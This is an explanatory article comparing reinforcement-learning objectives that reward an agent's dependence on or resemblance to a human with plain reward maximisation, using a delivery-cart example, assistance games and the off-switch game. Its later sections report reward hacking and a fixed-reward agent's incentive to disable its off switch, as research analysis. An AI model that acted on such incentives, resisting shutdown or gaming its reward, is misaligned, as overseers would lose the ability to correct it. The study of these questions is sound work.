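# Objectives that reward correlation with human behaviour compared with plain reward maximisation

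## The two kinds of objective and the measures they use

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. The score usually measures only performance on the task, such as points in a game, metres a robot walks or clicks on an advertisement. Some researchers add a second term that measures how the program's behaviour, effects on the world or internal state relate to a human's, and train the program on the sum. Part of the interest in this approach comes from AI safety researchers, who look for objectives that keep a system responsive to humans even when its designer has chosen the task score badly.

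Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The learner is the agent, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to every action in every state. The rewards from one run add up to the return. Since chance usually enters both the environment and the policy, the designer compares the expected return, which is the average over many runs. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the designer as specifying what the agent should achieve and leaving the agent to learn how. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward therefore affects the result only where it happens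 to help or hinder earning the reward.

In symbols, with $\pi$ for the policy and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the plain objective is

$$J_0(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

Plain reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest $J_0$, with no further term. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor; at 0.99 per step, in Murphy's illustration, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The discount changes how much the near future counts against the far one, and it leaves the contrast with the other kind of objective as it is. That other kind is

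$$J(\pi) = J_0(\pi) + \lambda\, C(\pi).$$

Here $C$ is the coupling term, a quantity that relates the agent to a human, and $\lambda$ is the coupling weight, the amount of reward added per unit of $C$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain objective. If $C$ is based on a distance that should be small, the distance enters with a minus sign.

*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2024) uses an objective of this kind for a robot that meets a person in a narrow corridor. The reward is $r + \phi\,TE$, where $r$ is the reward for the robot's own task and $TE$ is the transfer entropy, the number of bits by which the person's past actions reduce uncertainty about the robot's present action after accounting for the robot's own past. Transfer entropy is high when the robot sidesteps in response to the person's sidestep, and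 zero when it moves ahead regardless of what the person does. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the reward from the environment and $c$ measures how much one agent's action shifts another's. This objective is a precursor of the coupled objective rather than an instance of it, because all the agents were artificial.

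The formula does not fix the weight. Jaques and colleagues tuned theirs by trial, and they caution that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the balance between the two parts. In one of their games, the best setting for the part of the network that sends messages gave the environmental reward no weight. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) deliberately used only a coupling term. They trained an interface to turn a user's raw signals, such as hand gestures, into actions. The interface has no access to the user's task, so there was no $J_0$ to write down.

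### A two-choice example

The two objectives can conflict even in a very small problem. A human signals left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees the signal and picks left or right. The designer's reward, which is the reward the agent is given, is 1 for left and 0.8 for right, whatever the signal. The true value, which is how well the outcome serves what the human wants, is 1 if the agent's choice matches the signal and 0 otherwise. For example, the agent could be a delivery cart at a fork, where the left corridor uses a little less battery and the person who ordered the parcel points to where they are standing. The designer's reward accounts for battery use but not for where the person is.

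Murphy calls this type of problem a contextual bandit. The agent observes a context (here the signal), acts, and receives a reward, but it has no effect on which context comes next. The sum in $J_0$ therefore reduces to a single term. The set-up also assumes that the agent doesn't influence the human. This simplification matters because some methods, such as that of Reddy and colleagues, rely on users to adapt their commands to the interface.

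### Four ways to measure a relation

Write $X$ for the human's signal and $A$ for the agent's choice, and code left as 1 and right as 0 where a formula needs numbers. The match rate is the probability that the two are equal:

$$M = P(A = X).$$

Covariance asks whether two numbers tend to be high together, and the correlation coefficient rescales it, by the standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_A$, to lie between −1 and 1:

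$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,A) = \mathbb{E}[XA] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[A], \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,A)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_A}.$$

Mutual information counts how many bits knowing one variable tells about the other, and it is zero when the two are independent. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formula:

$$I(X;A) = \sum_{x,a} p(x,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,a)}{p(x)\,p(a)}.$$

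In the example, the signal $X$ has two equally likely values, so $A$ can carry at most one bit of information about it. Five simple policies score as follows.

| What the agent does | Match rate | Covariance | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the signal | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Copies it nine times in ten, at random | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| Does the opposite | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 1 bit |
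| Tosses its own coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always goes left | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 0 bits |

The agent in the table that does the opposite of what the human signals has the worst possible match rate. Its mutual information is still as high as the perfect copier's, because anyone who sees it turn right can infer with certainty that the human signalled left. Mutual information measures whether one thing depends on another, but not whether the dependence is the wanted one. This is clearly a defect for a cart at a fork, but in other settings the looseness is intended. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) starts from a reward for exact imitation between two agents, then relaxes it to a reward for high mutual information so that each agent can respond to the other without mirroring it.

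Correlation shows whether a relation is positive or negative, which mutual information does not, but it measures only linear relations. For example, a human might signal left, straight on or right with equal probability, coded as −1, 0 and 1, while the agent stays still on "straight on" and moves one step forward on either of the others. The signal fully determines the agent's behaviour, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits, yet the correlation coefficient is exactly zero. This is one reason why objectives loosely described as rewarding "correlation with the human" seldom contain a correlation coefficient. In these descriptions, "correlation" usually means dependence or resemblance more broadly.

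The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Using it in a coupling term requires a human policy, meaning the probabilities with which a human acts in each situation, or a model of that policy learned from data. If people in the agent's place would follow the signal nine times in ten, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin has a divergence of 0.74 bits from the human policy, and one that always does the opposite of the signal has a divergence of 3.32 bits. An agent that always follows the signal has a divergence of 0.15 bits, while one that follows it nine times in ten has a divergence of zero, so the most obedient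 agent is not the most human-like. The order of the distributions also matters. Measured from the human policy to the coin-tossing agent, the divergence is 0.53 bits instead of 0.74. If $P$ gives any probability to an action that $Q$ rules out, the divergence is infinite.

The divergence depends a good deal on how much detail the human policy contains. If the data record only that people go left half of the time overall, without the signals, the coin-tosser reaches a divergence of zero while ignoring the human completely. An agent can therefore match humans in general without depending at all on one particular human. The two measures are still closely related mathematically, since mutual information, as Belikov notes, is itself a KL divergence, from the actual joint distribution of two variables to the one they would have if they were independent.

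The match rate is also easier to add to a reward than mutual information is. Whether the agent matched the signal can be determined in a single round, so the match rate can go directly into the reward. An agent trained on $J_0$ plus $\lambda$ times the match rate is a plain reward maximiser with a better reward. Mutual information is a property of a policy over many rounds, so it can't be measured in a single round. Belikov's tutorial therefore rewards each step with the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities, which can be negative on a given step although its average never is. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues is, at each step, the KL divergence between the other agent's distribution over next actions and the average of that distribution over the actions the first agent might have taken. In expectation, this equals the mutual information between their actions. *Wanting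 to be Understood* keeps a buffer of the last 20 short stretches of interaction and rewards the change in mutual information that the latest stretches bring. All three methods need a model or an estimate of probabilities, and errors in it become errors in the objective.

### Three questions that sort the coupling terms

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reviews earlier objectives that use mutual information and sorts them by three choices. With slight changes, the scheme applies to any coupling term: which two variables the term relates, whose variables they are, and whether the agent tries to strengthen or weaken the relation.

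Objectives that use mutual information can measure different things, depending on which two variables they relate. In Belikov's example, which involves no human, an agent always turns left in one room and right in another. The mutual information between its action and the room is high. But its action never varies within either room, so the mutual information between its action and the next state, given the room, is close to zero. Terms that involve a second party also relate different variables. Jaques and colleagues relate one agent's action to another's, Reddy and colleagues relate a user's command to the change of state that follows it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate a human's unspoken goal to the whole course of events.

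*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the same formula as producing egoistic or altruistic behaviour depending on whose empowerment (roughly, whose capacity to affect what happens next) an agent maximises. Mutual information measures how strongly labels and outcomes are related, but not whether each label leads to the right outcome. Whether this does harm depends on whose labels they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point to skill discovery, a family of methods in which an agent invents numbered skills and learns to make them distinguishable. Swapping skill 3 and skill 7 does no harm there, but a swap does serious harm when the labels are a human's goals. In their two-goal case, one interface delivers the goal the human is pursuing nine times in ten, and a rewired one delivers the other goal just as often. The mutual information between goal and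 outcome is 0.9 bits for both, even though the human never gets what they wanted with the rewired interface.

In their corridor experiments, Jiang and colleagues tested robots that increased a person's influence on them and robots that resisted it. With physical robots, increasing that influence improved people's performance when the task was collaborative and lowered it when person and robot were competing. In simulation and in virtual trials, it had helped the other party in both settings. So a term that makes a robot more responsive to people may help or hinder them depending on the task.

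Four forms of the term have drawn most of the work, and they differ on these questions.

- Closeness to human behaviour penalises the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a human policy.
- Dependence on human commands rewards the mutual information between what a person signals and what then happens.
- Human empowerment rewards the largest mutual information that a person's actions could have with later states of the world, whether or not the person makes use of it.
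- Shared internal state, or homeostatic coupling, makes an agent's own need level, such as a simulated energy reserve, depend on the need level of another.

### Correlation between two rewards

Research on badly chosen rewards also uses correlation, but to relate two rewards to each other rather than an agent's behaviour to a human's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a designer's reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In their traffic example, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the real aim is short commuting times. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but reward hacking starts when an agent optimises speed so hard that this no longer holds. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead uses mutual information between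 the true reward and the proxy to count how many bits about the true reward a designer has to supply. It argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number.

The cart at the fork shows the difference between the two senses of correlation. If the base policy is an agent that tosses its own coin, it earns 1 for going left and 0.8 for going right, and has a one-half chance of matching the signal either way. The correlation between the designer's reward and the true value is therefore zero, so the designer's reward would not count as a proxy by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues. The correlation between the agent's choice and the human's signal, by contrast, depends on the agent's policy, so it can range from −1 to 1 without any change to either reward function.

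## What the added term changes in the best policy

Any policy for the cart at the fork consists of two probabilities, that of going right when the person signals right and that of going right when the person signals left. Setting each to 0 or 1 gives the four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Designer's reward | True value | Match rate | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
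| Always right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Follows the signal | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Reverses the signal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Under plain reward maximisation, the best policy is to always choose left. The person then gets the parcel only when they are standing on the left, which is half the time. Following the signal would lower the reward by 0.2 in every round where the signal is "right", or by 0.1 per round on average, and $J_0$ has no term that offsets this loss.

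With mutual information added at a weight of $\lambda$ per bit, the always-left policy still scores 1 and following scores $0.9 + \lambda$, so following scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. Reversing also scores $0.9 + \lambda$, so a larger weight puts ignoring the person at a greater disadvantage but never makes following score higher than reversing.

The tie between following and reversing the signals also depends on the signals being equally frequent. Suppose the person signals right six times in ten. Following then earns a reward of 0.88 and reversing earns 0.92, because reversing sends the cart down the left corridor, which earns more, more often. Both policies carry 0.97 bits of mutual information, so reversing is strictly better than following at every weight $\lambda$, and it beats always going left once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.08. Whether this cart obeys therefore depends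 on whether the person more often requests the corridor with the higher reward.

With the match rate as the coupling term, always going left scores $1 + 0.5\lambda$, following the signal scores $0.9 + \lambda$ and reversing it scores 0.9. Following is best once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2, and reversing is never best. The threshold stays at 0.2 however often the person signals right, because each time the cart follows a right signal it gives up 0.2 of reward and gains $\lambda$. To use the match rate, the designer must know which action answers which signal. This is trivial at a fork, but an interface that interprets unfamiliar hand gestures has to learn it.

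Covariance behaves like the match rate. In the original example it equals $(M - 0.5)/2$, so its threshold is 0.4. The correlation coefficient behaves quite differently. It is undefined for a cart that always goes left, and a designer might patch this by declaring it zero there. But take a cart that goes left on every left signal and goes right on a share $q$ of the right signals. Its correlation with the person is

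$$\rho(q) = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}},$$

which rises infinitely steeply from $q = 0$. Following one right signal in a hundred costs 0.001 of reward and yields a correlation of 0.07. Any positive weight therefore moves the best policy away from always left, though at first only to a token response. At a weight of 0.05 the best cart follows about one right signal in thirty. At a weight of about 0.12 the optimum jumps from following three right signals in ten to following all of them. A designer who took "correlation with the human" literally would get a cart that can score something for almost no obedience.

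### Why some optima jump and others slide

Expected reward is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, so in the cart example it is linear in the policy. Following right signals with probability $q$ earns $1 - 0.1q$ on average, which is highest at one end of the range of $q$.

In problems with many steps the return is no longer linear in the action probabilities, since an early action changes which states come later. It is linear in the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

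$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a), \qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_0(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures an agent can reach form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid. A linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners belong to deterministic policies. So a plain reward maximiser never needs to act at random. If two corners tie, every mixture of them ties too. At a match-rate weight of exactly 0.2, for instance, the cart scores 1.1 at every value of $q$.

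Mutual information has a different shape. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, rewrite the mutual information between a label and the states an agent visits as an average KL divergence: how far the behaviour under each label lies from the behaviour averaged over all labels. KL divergence is convex in its two arguments jointly, so with a fixed distribution of labels the mutual information is convex as well. Their labels come from skill discovery, but the argument carries over when the label is a person's signal. For the cart that follows right signals with probability $q$,

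$$I(q) = h\!\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(q), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Share of right signals followed | Reward | Mutual information | Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.138 bits | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.311 bits | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.549 bits | 0.980 | 1.007 |
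| 1 | 0.9 | 1 bit | 1 | 1.05 |

Following half of the right signals loses half as much reward as following them all, but it yields less than a third as much information. Partial compliance is not optimal at any weight, so the best policy jumps from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$ as $\lambda$ passes 0.1.

The last column also shows that an agent that learns by small adjustments can miss the best policy. At $q = 0$ the information rises at only 0.5 bits per unit of $q$, so the first few right turns raise the score only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. When $\lambda$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the best policy responds to every signal, but an agent that starts by always turning left loses score with each small step towards that policy. A designer who tried a weight of 0.15 and saw the cart ignore the person might wrongly conclude that the objective needs a larger weight, when only the training method does.

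A KL penalty curves the other way. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is, as strictly concave in the occupancy measure, and imitation by minimising a KL divergence from an expert's occupancy measure as a convex problem. Subtracting a strictly convex penalty from a linear reward gives an objective with a single maximum, which moves continuously as the weight changes. If people in the cart's place would sometimes take either corridor on either signal, then at every positive weight the cart also keeps some chance of taking each, though it goes left more often than people do. Increasing the coupling weight therefore changes the best policy gradually under a KL penalty, but abruptly at a threshold when the added term is the match rate or mutual information.

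### When a coupling term is only another reward

The match rate can be included in the reward by adding $\lambda$ whenever the action equals the signal. Any other quantity that depends only on the current state and action can also be added to the reward, provided the state includes the signal. This applies to covariance too if the average signal is fixed and known. In the cart example, the covariance term adds $\lambda/2$ to the reward for going left on a left signal and subtracts $\lambda/2$ for going left on a right signal.

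Mutual information does not reduce in this way, as the four deterministic policies show. Any reward on signals and actions gives a policy a score with two parts, one for what it does on left signals and one for what it does on right signals. Following and reversing together use the same parts as always left and always right, so the two pairs must have the same total score. Under mutual information, the first pair totals 2 bits and the second totals 0. No reward can therefore rank both following and reversing above both of the constant policies.

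Researchers who study the limits of reward functions call this pattern the XOR example, after the logical operation that is true when two inputs differ. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) finds that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, can express it, whatever the discount or the rules for moving between states. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) restates it with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies choose different actions in the two states and the unacceptable ones choose the same action in both. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that this is because a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal. Their example is the instruction "always go in the same direction", which no Markov reward can express.

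Two replies limit what follows from this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) dismisses a related counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies lead to the same outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer either. This is a good reply to cases of that kind, but it doesn't apply to the cart, because each signal occurs half of the time and all four policies produce different outcomes.

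A stronger reply is that a designer seldom needs the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate observe that a reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. Anyone who knows that the cart should follow the signal can reward that directly, without using mutual information. But Skalse and Abate consider this standard too easy to meet. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies along the way. The cart example supports this. With a match-rate weight of 0.3, each small step from always going left towards following the signal raises the score. With a mutual-information weight of 0.15, following the signal is also a best policy, but the first such steps lower the score.

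The KL penalty reduces halfway. Write $\pi$ for the agent's probabilities in some state and $\pi_H$ for the human's. Then

$$-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H) = \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log_2 \pi_H(a) \;+\; \lambda\, H(\pi).$$

The sum on the right is an ordinary reward, in which each action earns the logarithm of the probability that a human would have taken it. The remaining part, $H(\pi)$, is the entropy of the agent's own choice, which no reward on individual actions can reproduce. As Skalse and Abate note, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the unique best policy. For the same reason, none makes "follow the signal nine times in ten" uniquely best. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) accordingly classes reward plus entropy as a convex problem and plain reward as a linear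 one.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. One of them, regularised reinforcement learning, subtracts a function of the agent's action probabilities in the current state from the reward. A KL penalty fits this form once the human's log-probabilities are included in the reward. Regularised reinforcement learning can express tasks that Markov rewards cannot, but its score is still a sum with one part for each signal. The argument about the four policies therefore still applies, and a KL penalty cannot rank both policies that respond to the signal above both that ignore it. Mutual information can, because it depends on how the agent's behaviour differs between the two signals.

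*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with general utility as scoring a policy by an arbitrary function of its occupancy measure, a form broad enough to include all these terms. Subramani and colleagues prove that this form is exactly as expressive as an arbitrary function of many ordinary rewards, though matching it may require a separate reward for every possible transition. They suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ranking is tractable in general.

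A designer can also make the objective nonlinear without using an information measure. Skalse and Abate prove that a rule for trading off several rewards can be reduced to a single reward only if it is equivalent to a fixed weighting of them. "Save battery, but keep the match rate at 0.75 or more" is not a fixed weighting. The best cart under this rule follows every left signal and half of the right ones, and earns 0.95. No coupling weight makes this policy the only best one, since even at 0.2 it ties with every other value of $q$. A designer who wants to guarantee a minimum level of responsiveness while using as little battery as possible therefore needs a constraint rather than a weight.

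Human empowerment is another case, because it scores what a person could do rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example of requiring an agent to always be able to return to its starting state. If the designer knows how an environment works, an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal task there, but except in trivial cases no single reward does so across all environments. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version, empowerment also depends on the agent's own policy, since a robot that blocks a door reduces what the person can reach. A reward table that replaced it would have to change whenever the robot's policy did.

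### Rewards that change as the agent learns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with states, actions and rewards. In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure, such as the KL penalty minus the reward. "Reward is enough for convex MDPs", by Zahavy and colleagues, first proves that in some of these problems no fixed reward has the same best policies, although its title seems to suggest otherwise. Every fixed reward has a deterministic best policy, whereas an objective such as maximum entropy may have none.

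They then show that a sequence of rewards succeeds where a single reward fails. The method is a game between two algorithms. The first computes a reward from the average of the agent's past occupancy measures. In the simplest version, this reward is the direction in which the objective improves fastest from that average. The second, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on the reward. The average is then updated and the cycle repeats. The average of the policies converges on a solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds under standard assumptions.

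Learning from demonstrations is the simplest example of the mechanism. When the objective is the squared distance between the agent's occupancy measure and an expert's, the reward for each state and action is the expert's frequency minus the agent's average frequency so far. An agent that has turned right less often than the expert earns a positive reward for turning right until its average frequency exceeds the expert's, and then the reward becomes negative. Even if each policy in the sequence is deterministic, their average can match an expert who sometimes turns right and sometimes turns left.

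*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) traces this idea to Hazan and others (2019), who maximised entropy by repeatedly calling an ordinary planner. It also describes an alternative from Zhang and others (2020), which adjusts the policy directly along the gradient of a general utility. This method reaches the global optimum because the problem is convex in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy.

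Using a KL penalty to couple an agent to human behaviour requires no new kind of learning algorithm, so the computation differs little from plain reward maximisation. The objectives themselves remain different, however. The reward in each round depends on how the agent has behaved so far, so a designer cannot specify it in advance. Zahavy and colleagues point out that even the optimal reward from the game does not in general recover the right policy by itself. An agent that kept training on that reward alone could settle on a deterministic policy and lose its resemblance to people.

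The reduction gives much weaker guarantees for mutual information. Zahavy and colleagues compare GAIL, an algorithm that imitates an expert, with DIAYN, a skill-discovery algorithm. They find that GAIL minimises the same objective that DIAYN maximises, and that only the minimisation is a convex MDP. Their method still runs outside the convex case, but it gives only an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. The problem is that averaging policies can lose mutual information. If the policies for the cart alternated between following and reversing, each would have 1 bit of mutual information, but their average would be a cart that decides by coin toss and has none.

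DIAYN's changing reward can still train such a cart, without the guarantee. In the cart's terms, the reward for taking action $a$ on signal $x$ is

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x)},$$

where the current policy determines $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of the signal given the action. For a cart that already follows perfectly, every match earns 1 bit and a mismatch would cost infinitely much. For a cart that already reverses perfectly it is the other way round. The reward thus reinforces whatever code the agent has fallen into.

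Imperfect starting policies lead to the same split. One cart starts by going left on every left signal and following half of the right ones. On a right signal, turning right scores 1 bit and turning left scores −0.585 bits, so turning right becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.126, and repeated training leads the cart to follow every signal. The same values and threshold apply to a cart that starts by going left on every right signal and right on half of the left ones, but training leads it to go against every signal. With the coupling term, whether the person gets the parcel therefore depends on the starting policy, whereas a fixed match-rate reward with a weight above 0.2 leads both carts to follow the signals.

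### What each objective makes costly

Under the plain objective, any reward the agent gives up for the human's sake counts as a loss. A cart that follows one right signal in a hundred scores 0.001 lower than one that follows none, and no benefit to the person can make up the difference.

The added term changes what the agent is scored on, as well as how high the score is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people. The cart's battery reward scores an outcome, while a match-rate term scores how well the choice matches the signal, whatever the result. The combined reward can be treated mathematically like any other, but part of the agent's score still depends on how it acts rather than on what it achieves.

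The coupled objective penalises behaviour unrelated to the human, including behaviour that would have served them better. In a variant of the example, the true value depends on where the person is standing, they point the wrong way three times in ten, and the parcel has a label with the correct location. A cart that follows the signal delivers correctly 70% of the time, while a cart that follows the label always does. Both receive 0.9 from the designer's reward, because the person stands on each side equally often. But the label-following cart matches the signal at a rate of 0.7, and its choices carry 0.12 bits of information about the signal, compared with 1 bit for the signal-following cart. Adding either coupling term at any positive weight therefore gives the less accurate cart a higher total.

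A KL penalty can avoid this fault. If people in the cart's place would read the label and overrule the signal, the penalty favours doing the same, provided that the human policy comes from data that record the label. For the other two terms, the designer could replace the signal with the person's true location, but in many applications the designer can observe only the signal. Following the signal is sometimes the right choice, since the person's pointing would be the better guide if the label were wrong four times in ten. The match rate and mutual information rank following the signal first in both situations because neither depends on the label's reliability.

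## When a reward maximiser follows the human without an added term

The cart with the parcel label needs no coupling term if its designer can score it on true value. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for a correct delivery and is given the reliability of both the label and the person's pointing. As a plain reward maximiser, it then maximises its expected reward by going with the more reliable of the two, so it follows the person only when that makes a correct delivery more likely.

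The main alternative to adding a term generalises this idea. The agent maximises the human's reward, but it starts out uncertain what that reward is and has to learn about it from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this as a model that later work usually calls an assistance game.

### How an assistance game works

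A human and a robot act in the same environment. Before they start, chance draws a parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities of the possible values, but only the human sees which one came up. At each step both observe the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. They share one objective:

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

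Nothing in the formula rewards the robot for resembling the human or for depending on them. The human's actions matter to the robot because they depend on $\theta$ and so carry information about it. If $b(\theta)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the human act, its belief afterwards is

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\, b(\theta).$$

If a person walks to the coffee machine every morning, the values of $\theta$ under which they want coffee become more probable, and the robot has a reason to bring them some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot should not want coffee for itself, as it would if it adopted the reward it inferred.

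The human also has a reason to choose actions that inform the robot. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.52, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that the human prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that infers the human is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 in the first step but gains 3.2 in the second. The shared reward alone is enough to motivate the human to teach and the robot to learn.

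Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. If the robot follows its policy from this pair, a signal from the human that changes neither the state nor the belief has no effect on its behaviour.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed reward usually earns nothing more once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the reward removes that reason. Their robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

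A rational human who knows $U$ lets the robot proceed exactly when $U$ is not negative. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, while the best the robot can do without the human is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of $U$ or less than 0. Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 7, because the human switches the robot off when the action is worth −10. If the robot is certain that $U$ is +10, waiting and acting are both worth 10, so it no longer gains anything by keeping the switch.

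The result depends on the human's decision tracking $U$. If the human made the wrong call with probability $e$, waiting in this example would be worth $7-10e$, which beats acting at once only while $e$ is below 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

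$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi_H'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The positive part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decisions respond to $U$. The negative part is the loss that overruling would cause if it were unrelated to $U$, as a lightning strike would be. Their example of a negative $\Delta$ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and to irrational humans.

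Designers can make a robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this also makes it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but its value to its user peaked when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian estimate. Too much uncertainty reduced that value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

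### The cart with an uncertain reward

The same trade-off appears at the fork. Suppose the cart gets a reward of 1 for taking the corridor the person prefers, battery use no longer counts, and the person's signal is right nine times in ten. The cart may also have prior evidence about the person's preference.

| What the cart does | Reward at even prior odds | Reward when 95% sure of left | Match rate when 95% sure | Mutual information when 95% sure |
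|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 bits |
| Follows the signal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.584 bits |
| Reverses the signal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.584 bits |

At even odds the cart follows the signal without any added term. It also has no reason to reverse the signal, which the earlier cart did have when right signals were the more common ones. When it is 95% sure of left, it goes left even after a "right" signal, because the probability of left is then still

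$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.68.$$

In general the cart stops responding once its prior confidence exceeds the reliability of the signal, here 0.9.

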